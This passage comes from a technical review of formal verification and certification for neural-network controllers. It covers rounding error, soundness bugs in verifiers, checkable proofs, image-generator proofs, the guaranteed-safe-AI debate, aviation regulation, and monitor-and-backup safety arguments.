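Engineers can allow for rounding by proving a stricter limit than the one the system must meet. If rounding can shift the three-neuron network's steering correction by at most 0.01, a proof that the output in exact arithmetic never exceeds 0.09 guarantees that the computed output never exceeds 0.1. The hard part is proving that the 0.01 bound holds for every input in the set.

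Murray's own certifier works this way. It keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and adds a separate limit on the rounding error at every input within *ε* of the image. A larger Lipschitz constant wouldn't help, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The certifier rejects all the certificates that the searches had broken and takes milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. It certifies fewer images than a check that ignores rounding, but the loss was small except on the colour photographs. Measuring the network's rounding errors in advance, at higher precision, recovered most of that loss. ERAN, an older verifier that also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks in single precision and took more than ten times as long.

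The other option is to control how the computer does its arithmetic. According to Szász and colleagues, a verifier's bounds are valid for the deployed network if the verifier follows the machine's exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules, and the machine never varies them. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which represents numbers as whole multiples of a small unit. Such numbers add up to the same total in any order, as long as the total fits in the available digits. An aircraft maker that already freezes its hardware and software could accept these restrictions fairly easily, but a company that updates its graphics processors or libraries every few months would have to check each time that the old proof still applies.

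### Testing the verifiers

A counterexample is easy to check, but a verifier's report that none exists may result from a programming error. Comparing verifiers exposes such an error only if one of them finds a counterexample. In the 2023 competition, Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, reported that it had proved every property in a set of vision-transformer problems, and no other verifier found a counterexample. The result later turned out to be unsound. The ACT proofs that no other tool confirmed in 2026 came from the same problem set, which is a further reason to doubt them.

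Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built problems with known counterexamples that are hard to find. They chose a point near the edge of the permitted inputs and trained the network to get it wrong by a very small margin. At the same time, they used adversarial training so that the network would resist gradient attacks and answer correctly almost everywhere else. They kept a planted counterexample only if much stronger attacks failed to find it, including one with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps from each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In two networks they examined, the hidden points lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs the network classified correctly.

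A verifier that reports a proof for a problem with a hidden counterexample must contain an error. A test using such problems exposed errors in three well-known verifiers: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. Zhou and colleagues traced the errors in the first two to a library that both use. Some image networks contain a layer that slides a window across the image and averages the pixels inside it. The library calculated bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds, without warning, when the window moved by a different amount. On one network, both verifiers reported proofs of all nine properties that had hidden counterexamples. Their agreement added no evidence because both relied on the faulty library, and redundant programs can share a mistake in the same way. The library's developers have fixed the fault, but the cause of Marabou's errors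 is still unknown.

Edoardo Manino's problem set SAT ReLU contains networks built from logical formulas, 50 that can be true and 50 that can't, so the correct answers are known. In 2026 the organisers penalised a few tools on it, including CORA for one answer and SuperSimple for 14. On that year's version of SoundnessBench, they penalised α,β-CROWN once and NeuralSAT eight times. A tool can be penalised either for a false proof or for claiming a violation without a valid counterexample, so the scores don't show how many proofs were false.

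Such problem sets can reveal bugs but can't show that none remain. The averaging error appeared only in networks with a particular window setting, so a problem set without that setting would have missed it.

### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can also output a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) does this using Farkas' lemma. By this lemma, if a set of linear constraints has no solution, some combination of them produces an obvious contradiction. The multipliers used in that combination serve as the proof.

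The two-neuron network shows how this works. Suppose someone suspects that its output *y* can exceed 2.5. When both neurons are active, the constraints include

*y* = 2*x*₁, *x*₁ ≤ 1, *y* > 2.5

Multiplying the second constraint by 2 gives 2*x*₁ ≤ 2, so *y* ≤ 2, which contradicts the third. The proof for this case is little more than the multiplier 2. The full proof is a tree that splits on whether a neuron is active or inactive, and each branch ends with its own multipliers. The checker confirms that no case is missing and redoes the arithmetic, without using any information about how the verifier found the proof.

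Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and tested it on ACAS Xu properties. Producing the proofs made verification 5.7 per cent slower on average, and checking a proof was usually much faster than finding it.

The checker could have bugs too, but it is a much smaller program and so easier to get right. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) suggests proving the checker correct because verifiers themselves are usually too complex for such a proof. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a checker whose core is proved correct and which avoids floating-point instability. However, it doesn't support some basic shortcuts that verifiers use, so according to *PICID* (2025), it works only with small networks. The PICID verifier writes its proofs in a standard format that existing checkers can read.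 The verifier gave one unsound answer in its tests, and the proof mechanism identified the steps that might have caused it.

Proof size is another obstacle, because a proof with millions of cases needs millions of sets of multipliers. Verifiers also record many unnecessary intermediate results. Removing these made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025). *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) suggests replacing the network with a simpler one whose possible outputs include all those of the original. The proof then has two parts, one showing that the simpler network meets the specification and the other showing that its outputs do include all of the original's.

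Some researchers prove parts of a verifier correct. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to show that the part of their verifier that divides up the input set works correctly and always finishes. The proof does not cover the interchangeable routines that examine each piece.

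The competition doesn't yet require checkable proofs, which its organisers describe as a longer-term goal. Even a checked proof usually applies to the network as computed in exact arithmetic, so engineers still have to account for rounding error separately.

### No formula for a runway

For ACAS Xu, engineers can write "the intruder is close and straight ahead" as limits on a few numbers. They can't do the same for "there is a pedestrian in the picture", because no known formula separates the pixel values that show a pedestrian from those that don't, and a camera system that had such a formula could use it instead of the network.

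Proofs about image networks usually cover only small changes to sample images. They are useful against sensor noise and deliberate tampering, but they leave out most of what happens in front of a camera. When a pedestrian takes one step to the left, many pixels change from dark to light, by far more than the 8 brightness levels out of 255 that the strictest of the certified CIFAR-10 networks can tolerate. The proof doesn't cover the new image, even though a person would see the same scene.

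### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues tried to describe the controller's camera images with a second network. Their example is an aircraft that uses camera images to taxi along a runway. The second network, an image generator trained on pictures from a flight simulator, takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two other numbers for changes in the surroundings, and produces an image the camera might capture.

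Connecting the generator's output to the controller's input gives a single network with four inputs, rather than one per pixel, which is few enough for verifiers to handle. Katz, Corso and colleagues proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and steers it towards the centre for every picture the generator can produce within the chosen limits.

The 2025 and 2026 competitions included 60 problems about whether this combined network's output stays close to a simple linear formula in each part of the input space. In 2026, nine tools solved all 60, proving 59 of the properties and finding a counterexample to the other, so proving these properties is no longer the difficult part.

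To apply the result to a real aircraft, engineers would first have to show that, for every position of the aircraft, the image generator can produce something very close to any picture the real camera might take there. Katz, Corso and colleagues measured on samples how well their generator covers the plausible images, but they did not prove that it covers them all. Wet tarmac, a skid mark or a parked truck may be missing from the images it can produce.

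The generated picture must also match the position it is supposed to show. If the generator draws the runway as it would look from a metre further left, the proof covers the controller's response to the wrong picture. In another set of competition problems, a generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, and another network estimates the distance from the picture. In 2026 the two leading verifiers found violations in 12 of 21 problems and proved the property in 8. The source of a violation is hard to locate because the estimate may be wrong, or the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place.

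Engineers could check the generator with the zero-failure rule. Suppose they take 46,050 random pictures with the real camera, record the aircraft's true position for each, and find that the generator can closely match them all. They can then say with 99 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 in 10,000 pictures would lack a close match. If the controller uses 20 pictures in one taxiing run, at most 0.2 per cent of runs include an unmatched picture. The proof must also cover the small differences between real and generated pictures. The final claim would be a statistical bound for the conditions in which the engineers took the pictures, even though part of the argument is a universal guarantee.

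### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from single controllers to AI systems in general. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that a system should come with a world model (a mathematical description of how its actions affect its surroundings), a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The world model may include probabilities, so the proof can establish an upper limit on risk. They argue that tests alone can't give enough assurance for very capable systems, and that a checkable proof doesn't require anyone to trust the AI system itself.

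Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof applies only to a model of the physical world. Many of the dangers that worry people, such as the misuse of biology, involve cells and human bodies, which nobody can model accurately enough. Even with such a model, engineers would need detailed measurements of the current state of the world to use it. Dickson also doubts that AI will help enough with this work before the dangers arrive.

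Dalrymple and colleagues accept that their guarantees are relative to the world model, so the disagreement is about how good such models can become. David Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, argues that useful proofs are possible for driving as long as people state the assumptions. A well-known example is the set of driving rules that researchers at the car-technology company Mobileye published in 2017, which includes a rule for following distance. In a simplified version, two cars travel at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes a second to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared or more, while the front car brakes at 8 at most. The rear car needs at most 70 metres to stop and the front car at least 25, so a gap of 45 metres is provably enough.

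This proof does not require a model of the human body or of other drivers' intentions, but the proved property can still fail if one of the proof's assumptions is false. For example, if a wet road reduces the rear car's braking to 3 metres per second squared, the car needs about 87 metres to stop, and the proved gap is 17 metres too short even though the calculation is correct.

Dickson's doubt about help from AI looks weaker in 2026, at least for the proofs themselves. Murray developed the theory of the floating-point certifier and wrote the formal proofs with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT. The proofs are written in Rocq, a program that checks every step and accepts only valid ones, whether a person or an AI wrote them. Rocq doesn't check whether the definitions describe a real network on a real computer, so Murray audited the definitions, the axioms and the main theorem statements.

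The same division applies to the larger proposal. The chance of harm is at most the limit proved in the model plus the chance that the world departs from the model. If the proved limit is one in a billion, but the road is wetter than assumed on one trip in 10,000, the sum is about one in 10,000. For braking distances or a taxiing aircraft, engineers can measure how often the assumptions fail and improve them. Nobody has shown how to measure this for a general AI system that can act through people, markets and software, so Dickson's main objection remains unanswered.

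## What evidence do certification bodies accept, and how are the methods combined?

Every method leaves something unproved, so a developer putting a network into an aircraft has to persuade a regulator that the remaining risk is acceptable. As of December 2026, the two main aviation regulators have started with less critical uses, and neither has a general procedure for approving a network whose failure could be catastrophic.

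### Aviation

Aviation software is level A if its failure could be catastrophic, B if hazardous, C if major and D if minor. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) compares how European and American regulators deal with neural networks. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began by writing general guidance. At first it will accept only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service, and none in level A or B components.

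The second issue of EASA's guidance, from March 2024, adds requirements for the data and the training to the usual ones for software. Developers must

- show that the training and test data are complete, correctly labelled and representative of the operating domain;
- measure the network's performance on separate data that reflect real operation;
- give a numerical limit on how much worse the network may do on new inputs than in training, known as a generalisation bound;
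- show that small changes to an input don't upset the output;
- show that moving the network to the onboard computer hasn't made it worse.

A generalisation bound usually limits the average error over a distribution, so it can support the claim that few inputs fail, but not that none do. EASA treats formal methods as one possible way to meet its requirements. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* used formal methods to check the stability, robustness and intended behaviour of a network that estimates how long aircraft bearings will last. Maintenance crews on the ground use the estimates, so an error is much less urgent than one in a flight controller.

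Binding European rules are still some way off. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency had not answered them by September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June EASA (2026) published a draft third issue of its guidance, which covers networks that learn by trial and error and operations with no human present.

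The American regulator, the FAA, works from individual projects instead. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, recommends starting with fixed networks in low-risk uses and lists formal methods, system-level testing and in-flight monitoring as research topics. The FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical fixed networks might be possible in three to five years, between 2027 and 2029.

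One early project was a Collins Aerospace function that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact network in place of a slow calculation. The function is level D because the pilot makes the decision. Collins gave the FAA descriptions of the network, its operating domain and its training, along with test results. The two then agreed in writing on how such evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

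According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects developers to set requirements for six characteristics of the finished network: precision, behaviour inside and outside the operating domain, expected error, confidence in its output, sensitivity to input changes, and completeness of its data. Random tests can bound the error with a stated confidence, a Lipschitz constant can bound the sensitivity, and coverage measures are relevant to the completeness of the data.

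SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, through a committee they set up in 2019. If both regulators accept it, developers could use it for networks as they use DO-178C for ordinary software. It is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026, six months later than the previous target.

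SAE International and EUROCAE's draft *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only fixed networks trained on labelled examples, and only when the safety analysis assigns level C or lower. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The FAA is concerned that the draft puts more emphasis on how developers build a network than on evaluating the result. This concern is reasonable because a team can follow a careful training process and still produce a network with a narrow fault.

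### Roads and industrial plants

Outside aviation, ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks in any industry. *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN* (Fink, Adiego and colleagues, 2025) reports that both recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. It also describes the recommended way to write a specification: a safety engineer states the requirement in words, a control engineer turns it into limits on physical quantities, and a formal methods specialist translates those limits into a property that a verifier can read. The three often have to repeat this several times because each profession uses its own vocabulary.

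| Document | Status in December 2026 | Evidence named | Criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance, second issue | Published, not binding | Data completeness, performance tests, generalisation bounds; formal methods as an option | Levels A and B excluded at first |
| FAA roadmap | Published strategy, with project-by-project agreements | Formal methods, testing and monitoring, as research topics | Low levels first |
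| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Data quality, performance against set thresholds | Up to level C |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Formal methods | Recommended for high-risk systems |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Published | Formal methods | Recommended for high-risk systems |

Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, have no equivalent. Their main safety standard, IEC 61511, covers the automatic systems that shut a plant down when something goes wrong. Fink and colleagues point out that it doesn't consider neural networks for these systems. This matters at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where engineers are exploring the use of neural networks to control cooling towers and steer particle beams.

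An engineer at such a plant could still let a network run the cooling and leave the emergency shutdown to conventional equipment. In Fink and colleagues' example, the temperature should settle around 30°C and must never exceed 60°C. If a separate switch reliably cuts the heat early enough to keep the temperature below 60°C, a network error may disrupt the cooling but can't cause the temperature to exceed the safety limit.

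### Limiting the network's authority

The simplest protection is a limit on the output. One line of ordinary code can replace every steering correction above 0.1 with 0.1. With this limit, the three-neuron network meets its specification for all inputs, and engineers can check the added line by conventional methods. A correction within the limit may still be wrong for the situation.

Many dangers depend on where the machine is going, so a fixed limit on each output isn't enough. A common design combines the network with a simple backup controller that engineers trust and a monitor that selects which of the two controls the machine. The monitor has to switch to the backup early enough for the backup to keep the machine safe. Lui Sha described an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001).

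Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The backup controller can brake at 4 metres per second squared, the engine can accelerate the car at up to 2 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks the distance every tenth of a second. If the network accelerates as hard as it can until the next check, the car covers 2 metres and reaches 20.2 metres per second. It then needs another 51 metres to stop. The monitor can therefore leave the network in control as long as the obstacle is at least 53 metres away, and must brake if it is any closer.

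This rule keeps the car safe whatever the network does, because each successful check guarantees that the backup will still have room to stop at the next one. The engineers only need to prove properties of the brakes, the engine and the monitor, which are much simpler than the network. Delays and errors require a larger threshold. With one check a second, the threshold rises to 81.5 metres, and if the distance sensor can read 5 metres too high, it rises by another 5 metres.

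The FAA's roadmap asks why, in such designs, a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the main controller. Usually the reason is that it does the job badly. A car that brakes at any uncertainty, for example, is safe but impractical. The roadmap's other questions are harder, because engineers must show that the monitor's model of the machine is right and how confident they are that the backup is safe. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its backup has to keep it flying, which makes the backup more complicated and harder to prove safe.

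Specialists widely recommend this approach. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) calls for monitoring during operation and a predictable fallback. The final report of a three-year American project, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), assesses monitors and backup plans among other methods and concludes that safety-critical use still requires significant advances in assurance and certification.

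### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A distance monitor needs a reliable measurement of distance. When a network estimates that distance from camera images, engineers may add a second monitor that rejects images unlike those used in training. A simple version rejects an image if the classifier's highest score is low, on the assumption that the network will be less confident about unfamiliar images.

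These monitors reject some familiar inputs and accept some unfamiliar ones. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant tested them on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, using pictures from another collection, Tiny ImageNet, as the unfamiliar images. When set to accept 95 per cent of familiar images, the simple version also accepted 34.7 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Their improved version, which rescales the scores and slightly alters each image first, accepted only 4.3 per cent.

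Neither figure would be good enough for a monitor used alone. At ten images a second, rejecting 5 per cent of familiar images means 1,800 false alarms an hour. Engineers could require several rejections in a row before switching to the backup, but the monitor would then react more slowly.

The miss rate also depends on which unfamiliar images the testers choose. If the monitor rejected all of 459 images drawn at random from one kind of unfamiliar image, the zero-failure rule would give 99 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than 1 per cent of images of that kind. The result would give no bound for other kinds, and testers can't cover them all because nobody has a list of everything a camera might see.

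A familiar input can also cause a failure. The three-neuron network's fault lies in the middle of its normal range. If its training data included readings on both sides of the fault, a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would probably accept a reading of 4.5.

### The hybrid design for ACAS Xu

For a network with only five inputs, engineers can base the monitor on a proof. In *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021), Damour and colleagues, a team led by Airbus, proposed a hybrid of the networks and the original tables:

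1. Before flight, divide the possible encounters into small boxes.
2. Use a verifier to check whether the network's advice is consistent with the tables throughout each box.
3. Store the original table entries for every box where the proof fails. These entries form the safety net.
4. In flight, find the box that contains the current encounter. Use the network if the box has a proof, and the stored entries if it doesn't.

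The monitor only compares five numbers with the limits of a box, so it can be ordinary software that engineers verify in the usual way. It also lacks the miss rate of image monitors, because the boundary between proved and unproved inputs is exact. An incomplete proof is still useful, since a verifier that runs out of time on a box only makes the safety net larger.

The design is worthwhile only if the networks imitate the tables closely enough to keep the safety net small. Existing aircraft computers have room for the networks and only about 5 per cent of the table that Julian and colleagues describe. If turns made up a sixth of the entries, the disagreements that Boniol and colleagues found on at least 30 per cent of turns would alone fill that space.

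Consistency with the tables is also a limited specification. The hybrid inherits any mistake in the tables. Where several advisories count as consistent, the network could advise a left turn and the safety net a right turn a second later, as the aircraft crosses from one box to the next. Engineers would therefore still have to check the closed loop.

### A combined safety argument

Suppose a network controls a machine and reads its sensors ten times a second. A verifier has proved that the network meets its specification in a set of boxes, and 99 per cent of the inputs in service fall inside them. For the other 1 per cent, engineers run 46,050 random tests without a failure, which shows with 99 per cent confidence that the failure probability there is below 10⁻⁴. Over all inputs, the failure probability is then at most

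0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶

Without the proof, the engineers would need about 4.6 million tests to show the same thing. With it, they may still have to draw that many inputs to find 46,050 outside the boxes, but they only have to judge the network's output for those 46,050. This saves a lot of work if each judgement requires an expert or a slow simulation.

The 99 per cent figure is a measurement and can change. If new traffic patterns put 5 per cent of inputs outside the boxes, the bound rises to 5 × 10⁻⁶, even if the proof and the tests remain valid.

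An hour contains 36,000 inputs, so the expected number of wrong outputs is at most

36,000 × 10⁻⁶ = 0.036 per hour

or about one every 28 hours. If every wrong output caused a catastrophe, this bound would be 36 million times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

More testing could close the gap in theory, but it would take about 1.7 × 10¹² failure-free tests outside the boxes. As with any very long simulated test, the result would be only as reliable as the engineers' model of real use, so they need other kinds of evidence.

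Successive inputs resemble one another, so wrong outputs tend to come in runs. If each wrong output has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, a run lasts ten outputs on average, and 0.036 wrong outputs per hour amount to only 0.0036 runs per hour. Engineers have to test realistic sequences of inputs to justify the 90 per cent figure, because separate random inputs give no information about runs.

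The machine may be able to recover from a short run of wrong outputs. Suppose engineers prove that two in a row are harmless and only a third is dangerous. If failures were independent, three in a row would occur about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ times per hour, and the system would easily meet the limit. With the 90 per cent chance that one wrong output follows another, dangerous runs occur 0.0029 times per hour, barely below 0.0036. Engineers who know nothing about how failures cluster can claim only that the rate is at most 0.036/3, or 0.012 per hour, because each dangerous run contains at least three wrong outputs. The proof of recovery also assumes that the outputs after a short run stay correct for long enough to bring the machine back to safety.

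If a monitor and an independent backup rescue the machine from all but one dangerous run in a thousand, the rate falls to 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. To reach 10⁻⁹ per hour, they may fail in only about one dangerous run in three million. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 13 million dangerous runs, all ending in a successful rescue.

| Evidence | Upper limit on dangerous events per hour | Main assumption |
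|---|---|---|
| Proof for 99% of inputs, random tests for the rest | 0.036 | The tests match real use |
| Wrong outputs come in runs of ten on average | 0.0036 | The test sequences are realistic |
| Two wrong outputs in a row are harmless | 0.0029 | The model of the machine is correct |
| The backup fails once in 1,000 dangerous runs | 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ | This rate holds when the network has failed |
| The backup fails once in about 3 million dangerous runs | 10⁻⁹ | The same, at a far lower rate |

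The assumption about the backup is the hardest to defend, because whatever causes the network to fail may disable the backup too. If fog causes one in a thousand of the dangerous runs and also blinds the backup's sensor, the rate can't fall below 2.9 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, however reliable the backup is in clear weather. A different type of sensor, such as radar, would help more than a second camera.

A better way to use the backup is to have the monitor hand it every input outside the proved boxes, as in the ACAS Xu design, without waiting for the network to fail. In this example, the backup would control the system for 1 per cent of the time, or 36 seconds in an average hour. The network would then act only on inputs covered by a proof, so the argument would no longer depend on the random tests or on any assumption about runs of failures.

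The remaining risk comes from the backup, the monitor, the sensors, the onboard arithmetic and the specification itself. Engineers have established methods for most of these, but the backup must be able to handle all the unproved inputs, which may include the most difficult situations. Certified tables can do this for ACAS Xu. A network that reads camera images may have neither such a backup nor a set of boxes that contains 99 per cent of the images it will receive.

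Regulators don't yet give developers much credit for such protection. For conventional equipment, aviation guidance can allow a lower assurance level for one component if an independent component guards against its failures. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will not at first lower a network's level merely because it is part of a larger system. The FAA didn't allow Collins a lower level either, even though the company's network only advises a pilot on altitude.
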